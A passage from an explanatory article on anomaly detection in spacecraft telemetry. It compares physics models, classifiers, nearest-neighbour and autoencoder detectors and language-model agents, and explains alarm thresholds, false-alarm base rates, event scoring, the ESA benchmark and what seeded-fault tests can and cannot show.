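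Newer forecasters are small enough to run on a spacecraft. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) replaced Telemanom's LSTM with a different type of network and then shrank it. This cut the network's memory use by 97% to 59 kilobytes, less than half a percent of the 16 megabytes on a typical CubeSat (a small standardised satellite), and lowered its benchmark score only slightly.

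### Residuals from a physics model

Engineers can also calculate what a sensor should read from the laws of physics and the machine's known state, such as its valve positions, throttle setting or exposure to sunlight. The difference between the actual reading and the calculated one is the residual. Dividing it by σ, the typical size of the residual on healthy hardware, gives a score:

score = |y − y_model| / σ

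EUMETSAT's formula for ageing, yearly and solar cycles is similar to such a model, but simpler. The team chose the formula's form from its knowledge of the satellite, then adjusted one number at a time until the predicted temperatures matched the record. Excluding launch and early operations, the mean squared error was below 0.25, so the typical error was no more than half a degree. EUMETSAT used the formula only for de-trending, but the same formula could also score readings. If σ is 0.5, a reading three degrees warmer than the formula predicts for that date scores 6, even if the same temperature would be normal in summer. The score stays high for as long as the excess warmth lasts.

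Physics models suit hardware with little past data, because much of the information about normal behaviour comes from the design. The residual also has a direction and a physical unit, so engineers learn, for example, that a tank is three degrees too warm, not just that its data are unusual.

A physics model misses faults whose effects are outside the model or smaller than its error. It can also make a fault appear to be in the wrong place. If the sensor that supplies the model's tank pressure is faulty, the calculated flow will be wrong and a healthy flow meter will have a large residual. Wrong assumptions also cause false alarms, as in the Japanese thruster simulation whose tank pressures were too low for the first firing of the day.

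### Classifiers trained on labelled faults

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as faulty or nominal. Its output is a probability. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Here x₁ to xₙ are features of the data, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. A weighted sum (including b) of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%.

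*A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes a more elaborate classifier, built for a competition based on the ESA benchmark. The software computes statistics such as the mean, variance and slope for each segment of a channel. It also takes short patterns from labelled anomalies, slides them along each new segment and records how closely the shapes match. Several models evaluate each channel, another layer combines their results, and a final layer combines the channels. Each layer is trained on data that the layer below wasn't trained on, because otherwise the upper layers would give too much weight to models that had memorised their examples.

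The competition's labels put true anomalies and rare nominal events in the same class, so even an accurate classifier trained on them learns to flag planned calibrations as well as malfunctions. Allegrini and Pompei also note that precise labels are rare in the space domain.

Classifiers suit known, recurring faults and can name the type, as the Aerospace Corporation's network did for 24 simulated types. They are unreliable on new faults. If a classifier's probabilities for a fixed list of faults must add up to 100%, it will give an unfamiliar fault the name of a familiar one.

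No method performs best on every dataset. Goetze and colleagues found that, on ESA data, forecasting outperformed two kinds of classifier, one of which first converted the telemetry into images. But they cite earlier research in which direct classification did better than forecasting.

### EUMETSAT's side-by-side trial

EUMETSAT ran its nearest-neighbour detector and its autoencoder in parallel on Sentinel-3. The nearest-neighbour detector showed its results as colour-coded scatter plots, with new orbits drawn over the training data. For the autoencoder, a line plot showed the score over time with its threshold, next to the channel's readings.

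The nearest-neighbour detector and the autoencoder gave different results for a regulated voltage whose average dropped at one point while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged all the orbits with lower averages, and engineers could see from the plots that only the average had moved. The autoencoder flagged only one orbit. It had probably ignored the minimum and maximum, which took very few distinct values, so the drop in the average should have had more effect. Trollope and colleagues could not say for certain why it didn't. They thought engineers would probably have dismissed the single flag as a false alarm.

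On another channel, the autoencoder flagged two orbits for no visible reason. Engineers had to draw scatter plots of the inputs to confirm that these were false alarms. The plots showed nothing far from the training data.

Part of the nearest-neighbour tool's advantage came from its plots. The team had given the tools different displays to avoid duplicating work, but either display would work with either method. The remaining advantage is that a nearest-neighbour score is a distance, which engineers without training in data science can understand and check on a plot, whereas an autoencoder's score depends on network weights that have no engineering meaning. The line plots also helped when a channel contained steps and spikes but the score stayed low, because engineers could see that these features were normal without searching through older data.

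The nearest-neighbour detector often flagged a change one orbit earlier than the autoencoder, and it stopped flagging sooner when the change ended. This surprised the team, which considers autoencoders generally more accurate. A difference of one orbit hardly matters for a weekly report.

Trollope and colleagues withheld their accuracy figures because they considered them unrepresentative. They had deliberately included noisy channels and known anomalies in the test, and had changed the autoencoder's settings during it. They write that both tools are highly accurate when the training data are well defined, but readers can't check this without the figures. Their grading rules also favoured lasting changes, counting any long-term change as a correct detection, however small. A spike that lasted less than one orbit and appeared only in the average counted as a false alarm, so a detector could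 have lost marks for finding a real but brief fault.

### Language models that investigate flags

A language model can use records that numerical detectors don't, such as command logs, operating schedules and old anomaly reports. An agent is a language model that can also run software tools and choose its next step based on the results. When a detector flags a possible anomaly, an agent can gather the related records and propose causes, which engineers otherwise do by hand.

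The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace and Google prototype AI-assisted monitoring of satellite constellations* (2026) describes a proof of concept, developed with Google, that compares anomalies with recent payload tasks and space weather, then lists possible causes. In one example, a momentum wheel, which helps control a satellite's orientation, oscillates only when a particular payload is active. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

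*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) describes a small language model developed for the network, the antennas that NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. Researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory trained the model on discrepancy reports, the written records of past problems, which it uses to classify detected anomalies and add context. They ran it on the laboratory's own servers to keep the data private.

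Some designs leave the scoring entirely to conventional detectors. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) presents SpaceHMchat, which turns a typed request into commands that load a trained detector and run it on the chosen data. In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026), language models write compact detectors as code. Engineers can read and test the code before use, and the language model doesn't have to take part in the monitoring.

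Tests support this division of labour, because language models have done poorly at finding anomalies in the readings themselves. Liu and colleagues tested two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and left out commercial models because aerospace organisations often can't send confidential telemetry to an outside company. When the models forecast a single channel and the software scored the errors, about 70% of the decisions about whether to raise an alarm were correct. In every other set-up, including all those with several channels, accuracy was between 41% and 57%, about the same as guessing. The models often mistook ordinary fluctuations in healthy channels for anomalies.

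Language models did better than trained detectors on single channels, where their forecasts had an average F1 score of 0.71, against 0.53 for the best of three trained detectors. With several channels, the trained detector GCAD scored above 0.9, while the best language model scored below 0.6.

Liu and colleagues also tried Qwen3 on 45 channels from a real satellite failure in July 2022, when a gyroscope fault spread through the control system and caused structural damage. The model's forecasts triggered an alarm soon after the fault began, but also two false alarms before it. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms. Automatically retrieving similar normal data instead produced a false alarm that lasted more than four minutes. The test covered one event and one model, so it doesn't show how often either approach would work.

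Stanzione and colleagues asked five language models to interpret their cloud-storage recordings, supplied as plots, summary statistics or written descriptions. Most of the models labelled almost every recording anomalous. They named an affected channel correctly in only 1% to 2% of cases on average, and telling them an anomaly was present raised this by about 7 percentage points. Each model had to answer in one step without tools, so an agent that could query the data might do better.

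McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested multi-step diagnosis. They simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults and gave 12 language models snapshot readings from eight sensors, so the models didn't have to interpret long recordings. At each turn, a model named a fault, chose an action such as refilling the tank, and chose a sensor to read next. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on the first try 61% of the time. The three open-weight models scored 13% to 15%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing.

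The better models usually found the fault within a few turns, but they got feedback from the simulation after each wrong answer. An engineer with a real machine may find out that a diagnosis was wrong only after replacing a part, so first-try accuracy is more relevant.

### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong score and a wrong diagnosis cause different problems. If a score is too high, an engineer plots the data, compares them with the training data and finds nothing unusual. Unlike a score, a diagnosis includes a proposed cause, so an engineer who accepts a wrong diagnosis may replace a healthy part and leave the faulty one in place, or may close the investigation because the proposed cause is harmless.

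The quality of an explanation only partly indicates whether the diagnosis is right. McCabe and colleagues had a separate language model rate the soundness of each explanation from 0 to 100 without knowing the true fault. Explanations of correct diagnoses averaged 87, but those of wrong diagnoses averaged about 64 to 75. The ratings were useful as a filter, because when the team made one open-weight model try again after a low rating, the accuracy of its first submitted diagnosis rose from 32% to 65%. About a third of its submitted diagnoses were still wrong, and each came with an explanation.

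The models often confused two of the espresso machine's faults, a broken heating element and a thermostat stuck in the off position. Both leave the boiler cold, so "The boiler is cold because the heating element has failed" is a plausible explanation in either case, even when it is wrong. Only a voltage reading shows whether it is true. If voltage is reaching the element, the thermostat is working and the element has failed.

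Language models can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examined failures on a test of industrial agents and found made-up equipment identifiers and sensor readings. It recommends using conventional database software for counting and look-ups. Engineers therefore need to check that each reading and event cited in a diagnosis exists in the original records. They then need to consider what else could have caused the same readings, and which measurement would distinguish between the causes.

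### Matching the method to the task

The simplest option may be enough. Trollope and colleagues suggest applying ordinary limits to each orbit's statistics as well as to the raw readings. This fixed rule requires no machine learning and very little computing power. On XMM-Newton, where the thermostat's temperature cycle slowly narrowed, a lower limit on the standard deviation could have raised an alarm well before the tank became too cold.

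Engineers can also combine methods, though each added detector brings its own false alarms. Forecasting catches sudden jumps within the seasonal range, while a nearest-neighbour detector with fixed training data can catch slow drift once it leaves that range.

| Method | Data needed | Suits | Often misses | Speed | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits on statistics (fixed rule)** | Enough history to set the limits | Changes in average or variability | Unusual combinations within limits | Very fast | Very easy |
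| **Nearest neighbours** | Nominal data from all seasons and modes | New values or combinations | Jumps to values normal in another season | Slows as the training set grows | Easy with scatter plots |
| **Autoencoder** | Plenty of nominal data | Broken relationships between channels | Small faults in one of many channels | Fast once trained | Hard |
| **Forecasting** | Nominal sequences, ideally with commands | Sudden changes, wrong timing | Slow drift, frozen single channels | Fast once trained; can run on board | Moderate: plot forecast against reading |
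| **Physics model** | Design knowledge and some test data | Known physical effects, hardware with little history | Effects outside the model | Instant for a formula, slow for a detailed simulation | Easy if engineers know the assumptions |
| **Trained classifier** | Many labelled faults | Known, recurring faults | New types of fault | Fast once trained | Varies with the model |
| **Language-model agent** | Flags, logs, reports and access to tools | Gathering context and suggesting causes | Anomalies in raw multi-channel data | Slowest | Slow: check every cited fact and rival causes |

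## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but causes more false alarms. Kotowski and colleagues required every detector in the ESA benchmark to include a threshold, because operators need a clear boundary between data that require attention and data that don't.

### Fixed thresholds

A common fixed threshold is a set number of standard deviations from the mean. If a channel's healthy readings follow a normal distribution, 0.3% of them lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one in a million lie more than five.

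Kotowski and colleagues applied both thresholds directly to the readings of two satellites, using a statistical rule and no machine learning. The benchmark calls the satellites Mission 1 and Mission 2 because ESA anonymised the data. In these results, a hit is the detection of any annotated event, including rare nominal ones.

| Data | Threshold | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission 1, 6 channels** | 3 standard deviations | 0.1% | 43% |
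| **Mission 1, 6 channels** | 5 standard deviations | 29% | 17% |
| **Mission 2, all channels** | 3 standard deviations | 1.4% | 99.7% |
| **Mission 2, all channels** | 5 standard deviations | 20% | 97% |

Real telemetry is far from normally distributed. Kotowski and colleagues blame most of the false alarms on noise and uneven sampling. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations lost more than half of the hits on the Mission 1 channels but hardly any on Mission 2. This is probably because 585 of Mission 2's 644 events fall outside the range of its nominal readings, so even a wide threshold catches them.

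Engineers can avoid assuming that scores follow a normal distribution by setting the threshold at a percentile of past scores. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for two of its detectors, using the 99.9th percentile of scores from a separate validation period. The percentile determines the rate of flags in advance. If later data resemble the validation data, one reading in 1,000 crosses the threshold even when nothing is wrong, which is about nine a day with a reading every 10 seconds.

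### Thresholds that adapt to the data

Telemanom, NASA's forecasting detector, uses a dynamic threshold that rises with recent forecast errors, so a channel that becomes noisier doesn't cause constant flags. A long fault can raise the threshold in the same way. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.05, three standard deviations above the mean error. If a fault lifts the recent mean to 0.06 and the standard deviation to 0.02, the threshold rises to 0.12, and errors between 0.05 and 0.12 no longer cause a flag.

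Telemanom's original code also never counts smoothed errors below 0.05 as anomalous, however unusual they are for the channel. NASA's paper barely documents this minimum. Kotowski and colleagues tested one version without a minimum and another with a minimum of 0.007, which they chose after looking at errors in the training data. On six channels of Mission 1, the version without a minimum had a precision of 15% and a hit rate of 89%. With the minimum, precision rose to 99.9% and the hit rate fell to 42%. The version with the minimum was the best detector on those channels by the benchmark's main score, so the ranking depended on one number set by hand. Kotowski and colleagues call their choice of 0.007 highly subjective and probably not optimal.

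Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often very large values will occur, including values larger than any observed so far. To set a threshold with it, engineers take the scores above some high starting level u and fit a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The threshold is:

T = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

Here p is the share of scores above u, and α is the share that should exceed the final threshold. If ξ is close to zero, the formula becomes T = u + σ · ln(p/α).

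Suppose u is 1, σ is 0.2 and 2% of scores exceed u. For an α of 1%, the threshold is 1.14 if ξ is zero and 1.17 if ξ is 0.5, so the shape of the tail hardly matters. For an α of 0.01%, the two thresholds are 2.06 and 6.26. The threshold for a very low false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on the tail's shape, which engineers have to estimate from few data.

Alcarria and colleagues used this method on the ESA data with an α of 1%, fitting the curve to the top 2% of scores. A month of readings at 30-second intervals gives up to 86,000 scores, so they could have read the 1% threshold straight from the data, as their software does when the fit fails. They warn that the actual false-alarm rate may differ from α, which is only a target.

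Each month, their software moves the threshold one-twentieth of the way to the newly calculated value, and never by more than 5%, so one month of faulty data can't raise it much. But if the scores double for a harmless reason, the threshold takes 14 months to move halfway to its new value, and the detector raises extra false alarms in the meantime.

### The daily load of flags

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 channels and the detector checks each one in 48 windows a day, one starting every half hour as in ATHMoS. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, those 48,000 daily checks produce 144 false flags. If an engineer needs five minutes for each, reviewing them takes 12 hours.

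EUMETSAT's Sentinel-3 satellites each report about 46,000 parameters and complete about 14 orbits a day. Checking each parameter once per orbit, at the same false-alarm rate, would produce nearly 2,000 false flags a day per satellite. Trollope and colleagues monitored only some of the parameters, because running their detectors on all of them would have overloaded the team.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002% to produce only one false flag a day in the 1,000-channel example. Few detectors get close to that rate on single windows, so operators usually add rules about how long a deviation must last or how many channels must show it.

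### Persistence and agreement between channels

A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the score stays high. Requiring two high scores in a row would cut false alarms from 144 a day to about three a week if they were independent, but they tend to cluster. ATHMoS's 90-minute windows overlap, so a single brief disturbance appears in three consecutive windows and would still raise an alarm. Requiring high scores in windows that don't overlap would work better, but would delay the alarm by at least 90 minutes.

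EUMETSAT's nearest-neighbour tool combines persistence with severity. It flags a channel for engineers if 30% of the data points in the report are yellow outliers, 5% are orange, or a single one is red. A weekly report covers about 100 orbits, so the tool does not flag a mild (yellow) fault that lasts only one orbit. The fault has to affect about 30 orbits, or roughly two days of flight.

A voting rule requires several channels to deviate together. To look for debris impacts, the EUMETSAT team required outliers in at least 7 of 13 channels from the satellite's attitude control system. If each channel were independently an outlier 5% of the time, at least seven would deviate together by chance about once in a million orbits. Real channels aren't independent, because a manoeuvre disturbs many of them at once, so the team also had to mask known operations. Voting suits events that should affect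 many channels, but a seven-channel threshold will always miss a fault confined to three.

Repeated alarms for one event are a separate nuisance. Kotowski and colleagues found that an isolation forest detector, tested on six Mission 1 channels, raised an average of about 59 separate alarms for every event it detected. Alcarria and colleagues merge flags less than six hours apart, as satellite operations centres do. Merging shortens the list of alarms, but it can also join a false alarm to a real anomaly that starts a few hours later.

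### Why most flags can be false

The load depends mainly on the number of checks, but the share of flags that are real also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a fault is present in 1% of tests, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 tests, 100 have a fault, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy tests, so 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are real. Of the 9,410 tests without a flag, five, or about 0.05%, have a fault.

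In general, if f is the share of tests with a fault, h the hit rate and a the false-alarm rate:

precision = f·h / [f·h + (1 − f)·a]

The same detector gives very different results when the fault rate changes.

| Tests with a fault | Flags that are real | Unflagged tests that hide a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| **1%** | 16% | 0.05% |
| **10%** | 68% | 0.6% |
| **50%** | 95% | 5% |

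On mature hardware with few faults, most flags are false and unflagged data is usually fault-free. A new engine early in development is closer to the bottom rows, where engineers can trust most flags from the same detector but can be much less sure that unflagged data is fault-free. Engineers seldom know the fault rate of new hardware, so they can't get either percentage from the detector's test results.

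Even a flag that is probably false is evidence of a fault. In the 1% example, it raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 16%. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also flags the test, the probability rises to 78%. Two detectors that read the same channels and were trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching the last few faults. In the 1% example, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% increases it to 66%.

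Benchmarks with many anomalies can therefore overstate the precision a detector would have where anomalies are rarer. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024), in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, tested 30 detectors on short recordings from a small experimental ESA satellite. The best neural network falsely flagged 4 of 416 nominal recordings and missed 8 of 113 anomalous ones, a precision of 96%. But 21% of the test recordings were anomalous. With the same error rates, precision would be 49% if 1% were anomalous, and 9% if 0.1% were.

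### EUMETSAT's measure of paranoia

Precision can look good even when most flags are useless, if the people scoring the detector count every genuine novelty as a hit. Trollope and colleagues count them this way, because a detector that finds data unlike its training data has worked correctly. To measure the wasted effort, they add a second figure, "paranoia", the probability that an expert will consider a flagged outlier to be normal behaviour:

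paranoia = (harmless novelties + false positives) / all flags

Suppose a detector raises 100 flags. Ten point to real anomalies, 70 to harmless novelties such as an unusually warm season, and 20 to data that don't differ from the training data. Precision as EUMETSAT defines it would be 80%, because 80 flags point to something new. Paranoia would be 90%, because 90 flags don't point to real anomalies. If precision counts only real anomalies, it is 10%, and paranoia is 1 minus precision.

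Naming harmless novelties separately from false positives is useful because the two have different remedies. The remedy for false positives is a better detector or threshold. For harmless novelties, the EUMETSAT team added knowledge about the satellite, such as its operations schedule and the expected effect of ageing.

The paranoia score is also accurate only if the expert is right. If engineers had dismissed the first flags on Sentinel-3A's loose temperature sensor, those flags would have raised the score even though they were correct. Suppressing such flags would lower the score but make the detector worse.

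### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The best threshold depends on how serious a missed fault is compared with a false alarm. Suppose engineers can choose between two settings for 10,000 tests, 100 of which have a fault.

| Setting | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold** | 95% | 5% | 5 | 495 |
| **High threshold** | 80% | 0.5% | 20 | 50 |

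The high threshold avoids 445 false alarms but misses 15 more faults, so the low threshold is better if a miss does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm. If checking a flag takes two hours, a miss has to do harm equivalent to more than about 60 hours of work. A missed defect that destroys an engine in its next firing easily exceeds that. On a satellite whose limit checks and on-board protection still work, a miss may only mean that engineers find a slow change a few weeks later, so the high threshold may be better.

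The break-even point depends on the fault rate. If faults are ten times rarer, the low threshold is worthwhile only when a miss is at least about 300 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Automatic responses also change the consequences of a false alarm. A false shutdown on a test stand wastes a firing, as in the Green Run, but one in flight can cause the loss of the vehicle.

This calculation gives every false alarm the same weight, which is accurate only when there are few of them. As flags accumulate, each one takes attention away from the others, and a team that has seen many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Satellite operators put heavy weight on avoiding false alarms. In the ESA benchmark, Kotowski and colleagues gave this the highest priority, along with finding the events, because false alarms take effort to resolve and deter operators from using the system at all. They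 ranked identifying the right subsystem and channels next, and precise timing much lower.

### Testing on later data

To test a detector fairly, engineers train it on earlier data and test it on later data, because in operation only past data is available. If they shuffle the recordings before splitting them, parts of the same fault or season can end up in both sets, and the detector can score well by recognising patterns it was trained on.

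The ESA benchmark trains detectors on the first half of each mission and tests them on the second. That gives 84 months of training data for Mission 1 and 21 months for Mission 2, with the last three months of each reserved for validation. Kotowski and colleagues had to modify the testing software they started from because, by default, it trained some detectors on the whole record, including the test data. The OPS-SAT benchmark instead assigns its recordings to the training and test sets at random.

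Later data can also influence a detector's design. Alcarria and colleagues kept a strict split by training month by month, but they chose the type of detector for each mission after comparing statistics from both complete missions. An operator in the second month of a flight couldn't have made that comparison. Alcarria and colleagues suggest starting with a generic detector and choosing the type later, but the generic detectors they tried had performed poorly. Their claim that the system can begin work in the second month is therefore weaker than the monthly test suggests.

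The alarm threshold needs the same care. If engineers choose it using the test results, the score measures how well they could have done with hindsight.

### Scoring events instead of data points

Scoring each data point separately gives long anomalies too much weight. Suppose a record contains one ten-hour anomaly and nine five-minute anomalies. A detector that finds only the long one has a hit rate of 93% by data point and 10% by event. Scoring by event is more useful, because an engineer who receives one flag inside an anomaly will look at the data around it. People are also most likely to notice long anomalies without help.

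Event scoring has its own loophole. A detector that flags the entire record raises one very long flag, which overlaps every anomaly and so counts as correct. It gets perfect precision and a perfect hit rate. Kotowski and colleagues close the loophole by multiplying precision by the share of nominal time that the detector leaves unflagged:

corrected precision = [true event flags / all event flags] × [unflagged nominal time / all nominal time]

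With this correction, a detector that flags everything scores zero, but one that flags a fifth of all nominal time loses only a fifth of its precision. That makes the correction mild for detectors that flag long periods.

To rank detectors, the benchmark combines corrected precision P and the event hit rate R in a single score:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

The score gives precision more weight than the hit rate. A detector with 90% precision and a 50% hit rate scores 0.78, while one with 50% precision and a 90% hit rate scores 0.55. A detector that misses half of all events can therefore rank above one that misses a tenth, if the first raises few false alarms. That suits ESA's operators, but it could be the wrong weighting for engineers deciding whether to fire an engine again. A related score, F2, gives more weight to the hit rate and would reverse the ranking.

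Developers design detectors to do well on whichever score a test uses. Allegrini and Pompei built their competition detector to keep only the most extreme features from each group of windows, because one confident detection inside an event earns full credit.

A detection can also come too early. ESA's operators preferred a moderately late flag to an early one, because they can't confirm an anomaly before it is visible and may mistake an early flag for a false alarm. On the six Mission 1 channels, 86% of Telemanom's correct detections started before the anomaly did. Kotowski and colleagues attribute this to its forecasting method and error smoothing.

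### Why point-adjusted scores flatter detectors

Many published results use a scoring method called point adjustment. If the detector flags a single point inside an anomaly, the scorer counts every point of that anomaly as detected, but it still counts points outside anomalies one by one. Kotowski and colleagues list point adjustment among the popular methods that researchers have criticised as too optimistic.

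Adjustment can give a high score to a detector that guesses at random. Suppose a record has 100,000 points, 10% of which belong to ten anomalies of 1,000 points each, and the detector flags a random 1% of all points. Without adjustment, its precision is 10%, its hit rate is 1%, and its F1 score, which weights the two equally, is 0.02. The detector is almost certain to flag at least one point in each anomaly, so adjustment counts all 10,000 anomalous points as hits. The number of false positives stays at 900, so with adjustment precision rises to 92% and F1 to 0.96.

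Event scoring shows that the detector is guessing. The ten anomalies count as ten hits, but the random false points are scattered across the record and form nearly 900 separate false alarms, so precision is about 1%.

### The older NASA data

For years, most research on spacecraft anomaly detection used two small datasets that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory released with Telemanom. One comes from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and the other from the Mars Science Laboratory (MSL), the Curiosity rover's mission. Together they contain short recordings from 82 channels, with 105 annotated anomalies.

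Ruszczak and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that nobody should use the SMAP and MSL data to compare detectors. Anomalies are far more common in these data than in real operations, which makes precision look better than it would be in service. Many anomalies are so obvious that a simple rule can find them. Some labels are wrong, so a detector can be marked wrong for a correct answer. The data also shift between the training and test sets, and the recorded commands have little meaningful connection with the channels, which puts detectors that use command data at a disadvantage. High scores on SMAP and MSL are therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on another spacecraft.

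### The European Space Agency benchmark

ESA's benchmark, which Kotowski and colleagues released in 2024, avoids many of these faults. It covers 17.5 years of telemetry from two missions, with 105 channels to monitor and 71 as supporting information. Of its 844 annotated events, the summary lists 148 as anomalies, although the counts for the two missions, 118 and 31, add up to 149. Nearly all the others are rare nominal events. Annotated events take up 1.8% of the data points in Mission 1 and 0.6% in Mission 2.

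The labels took several rounds of work. ESA's anomaly reports usually gave only approximate times and a few of the affected channels, and they often left out well-known problems. A machine-learning team searched the full recordings, ran detectors to find overlooked anomalies, and worked with the operations engineers on the annotations. Anomalies that neither people nor software noticed remain labelled as nominal. The start times are more reliable than the end times, which are hard to determine objectively.

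ESA also chose the missions because they had anomalies that are hard to find with ordinary limit checks. So the benchmark is hard, and its hit rates don't show how well a detector would do on everyday problems. The team left a third mission out of the tests because it had many gaps and few anomalies, most of them trivial.

In the first results, the best detector using all channels scored an F0.5 of only 0.06 on Mission 1, where false alarms reduced its precision by 95%. On Mission 2 the best score was 0.24, from the fixed threshold of five standard deviations. Detectors did much better on small subsets of channels, which give fewer opportunities for false alarms, with best scores of 0.79 on six channels of Mission 1 and 0.95 on eleven channels of Mission 2.

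Even the 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. No tested detector could tell anomalies from rare nominal events, so the main results count detecting either as correct. The Mission 2 subset consists mostly of rare nominal events with large, sudden changes. When Kotowski and colleagues scored only the nine real anomalies in that test, no detector identified them accurately.

### Results from 2026

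Several groups have since reported higher scores, but with different channels, training data and scoring.

| Detector | Data | Training and test | Precision | Hit rate | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alcarria and colleagues: autoencoder** | Mission 1, all channels | One month, then the next; no labels | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| **Alcarria and colleagues: clustering** | Mission 2, all channels | One month, then the next; no labels | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
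| **Nguyen and colleagues: graph attention network** | Mission 1, all channels | Benchmark's time split; labelled events | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| **Nguyen and colleagues: convolutional network** | Mission 2, 11 channels | Benchmark's time split; labelled events | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The two scores of about 0.70 from Alcarria and colleagues are well above the benchmark's first results for all channels, and their detectors needed no labels. They compare these scores with those of an earlier industrial system, which scored 0.42 on Mission 1 and 0.88 on Mission 2 with a fixed split. The new method was therefore better on Mission 1 but worse on Mission 2.

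The Mission 2 score is misleading for two reasons. First, the detector flagged about 20% of the time when nothing was happening, and because the mission has an annotated event every two days on average, a long flag can easily overlap one by chance. Second, the hit rate corresponds to 400 of the mission's 644 annotated events, but only 31 of those 644 are anomalies, so the detector could have missed all 31 and still earned the same score.

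On Mission 1, the running score was above 0.9 early on, when events were frequent and mostly of one type. It then settled between 0.7 and 0.8 as events became less frequent and more varied.

The figures from Nguyen and colleagues need more caution. They define accuracy as the number of detected events divided by the sum of detected events, missed events and false alarms. By that formula, accuracy can't exceed the hit rate, yet they report 98% accuracy and a 63% hit rate for the graph attention network. The most likely explanation is that they scored the networks by data point, which would mean their results can't be compared with other groups' event scores. Another of their networks has exactly the same five results on two missions, which suggests a copying error. The graph attention network also found only 1% of anomalies when trained on six channels, so its performance isn't stable.

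Goetze and colleagues report an F0.5 of 0.93 for their forecasting detector before they shrank it. That score is hard to interpret without knowing which channels it covers, since the version of Telemanom that scored 0.79 on six channels of Mission 1 scored only 0.06 on all of the mission's channels.

### Seeded faults

Real anomalies are so scarce that engineers also test detectors with seeded faults, which they introduce on purpose. They can alter a recording, for example by adding a jump to a temperature reading, or damage real hardware, for example by fitting a worn bearing. An altered recording only tests whether the detector responds to the pattern the engineers imagined. Damaged hardware also tests whether the fault affects any sensor, but it is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

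A perfect result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a detector finds all of 30 seeded faults. If its true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.095

If the detector catches all 30 faults in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost one in ten, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When a test of n faults has no misses, this limit is roughly 3/n. A single miss in the 30 trials would raise it to about 15%.

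| Trials without a miss | True miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| **3** | 63% |
| **30** | 10% |
| **59** | 5% |
| **299** | 1% |
| **2,995** | 0.1% |

The first row matters because engineers often spread their trials over many types of fault. Thirty trials spread evenly over ten types give only three trials for each, and three successes are little evidence of how reliably the detector catches that type.

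The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the seeded faults resemble those that will occur in service. Thirty copies of the same leak in the same recording amount to little more than one trial. Large faults are easier to seed and detect than small ones, so a test of only large leaks can't establish the miss rate for small ones. Engineers learn more if they vary the fault size, operating mode and unit, and report the smallest fault the detector finds reliably.

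### Failures that have never happened before

Statistics work worst for the failures engineers fear most. Goetze and colleagues cite a study of seven spacecraft over more than a decade that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies. Dividing these by type and spacecraft leaves only a few examples of each, and a new kind of failure has no examples at all. Ruszczak and colleagues point out that no dataset can contain a representative set of anomalies, because events common enough to be well represented would no longer be anomalies.

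The rate of such failures is equally hard to estimate. After 100 flights without a particular failure, its true rate could still be 3% per flight. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flights without that failure, all on hardware with no relevant changes. Rocket engines and spacecraft rarely fly that often, and engineers modify the design along the way.

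A detector doesn't fill this gap, because its hit rate is measured on faults that people already knew about or could imagine. In the earlier example, a test without a flag had a 0.05% chance of having a fault, but only because the detector caught 95% of faults. If a new kind of failure doesn't affect the monitored channels, the detector flags it only as often as it flags healthy hardware (5% of the time in the example). A missing flag is then no evidence of health, so if 1% of all tests have the failure, 1% of the tests without a flag have it too.

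## What the tools have found in service

A detector may flag a problem before anyone notices it, engineers may act sooner because of the flag, and their action may prevent a failure. Reports of success often merge these three claims, although each needs different evidence. Researchers can show an earlier flag by running the software on old recordings. Showing earlier action requires a record of what engineers did and when. Showing that the action prevented a failure also requires knowing what would have happened to the hardware without it.

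### Rocket engine tests

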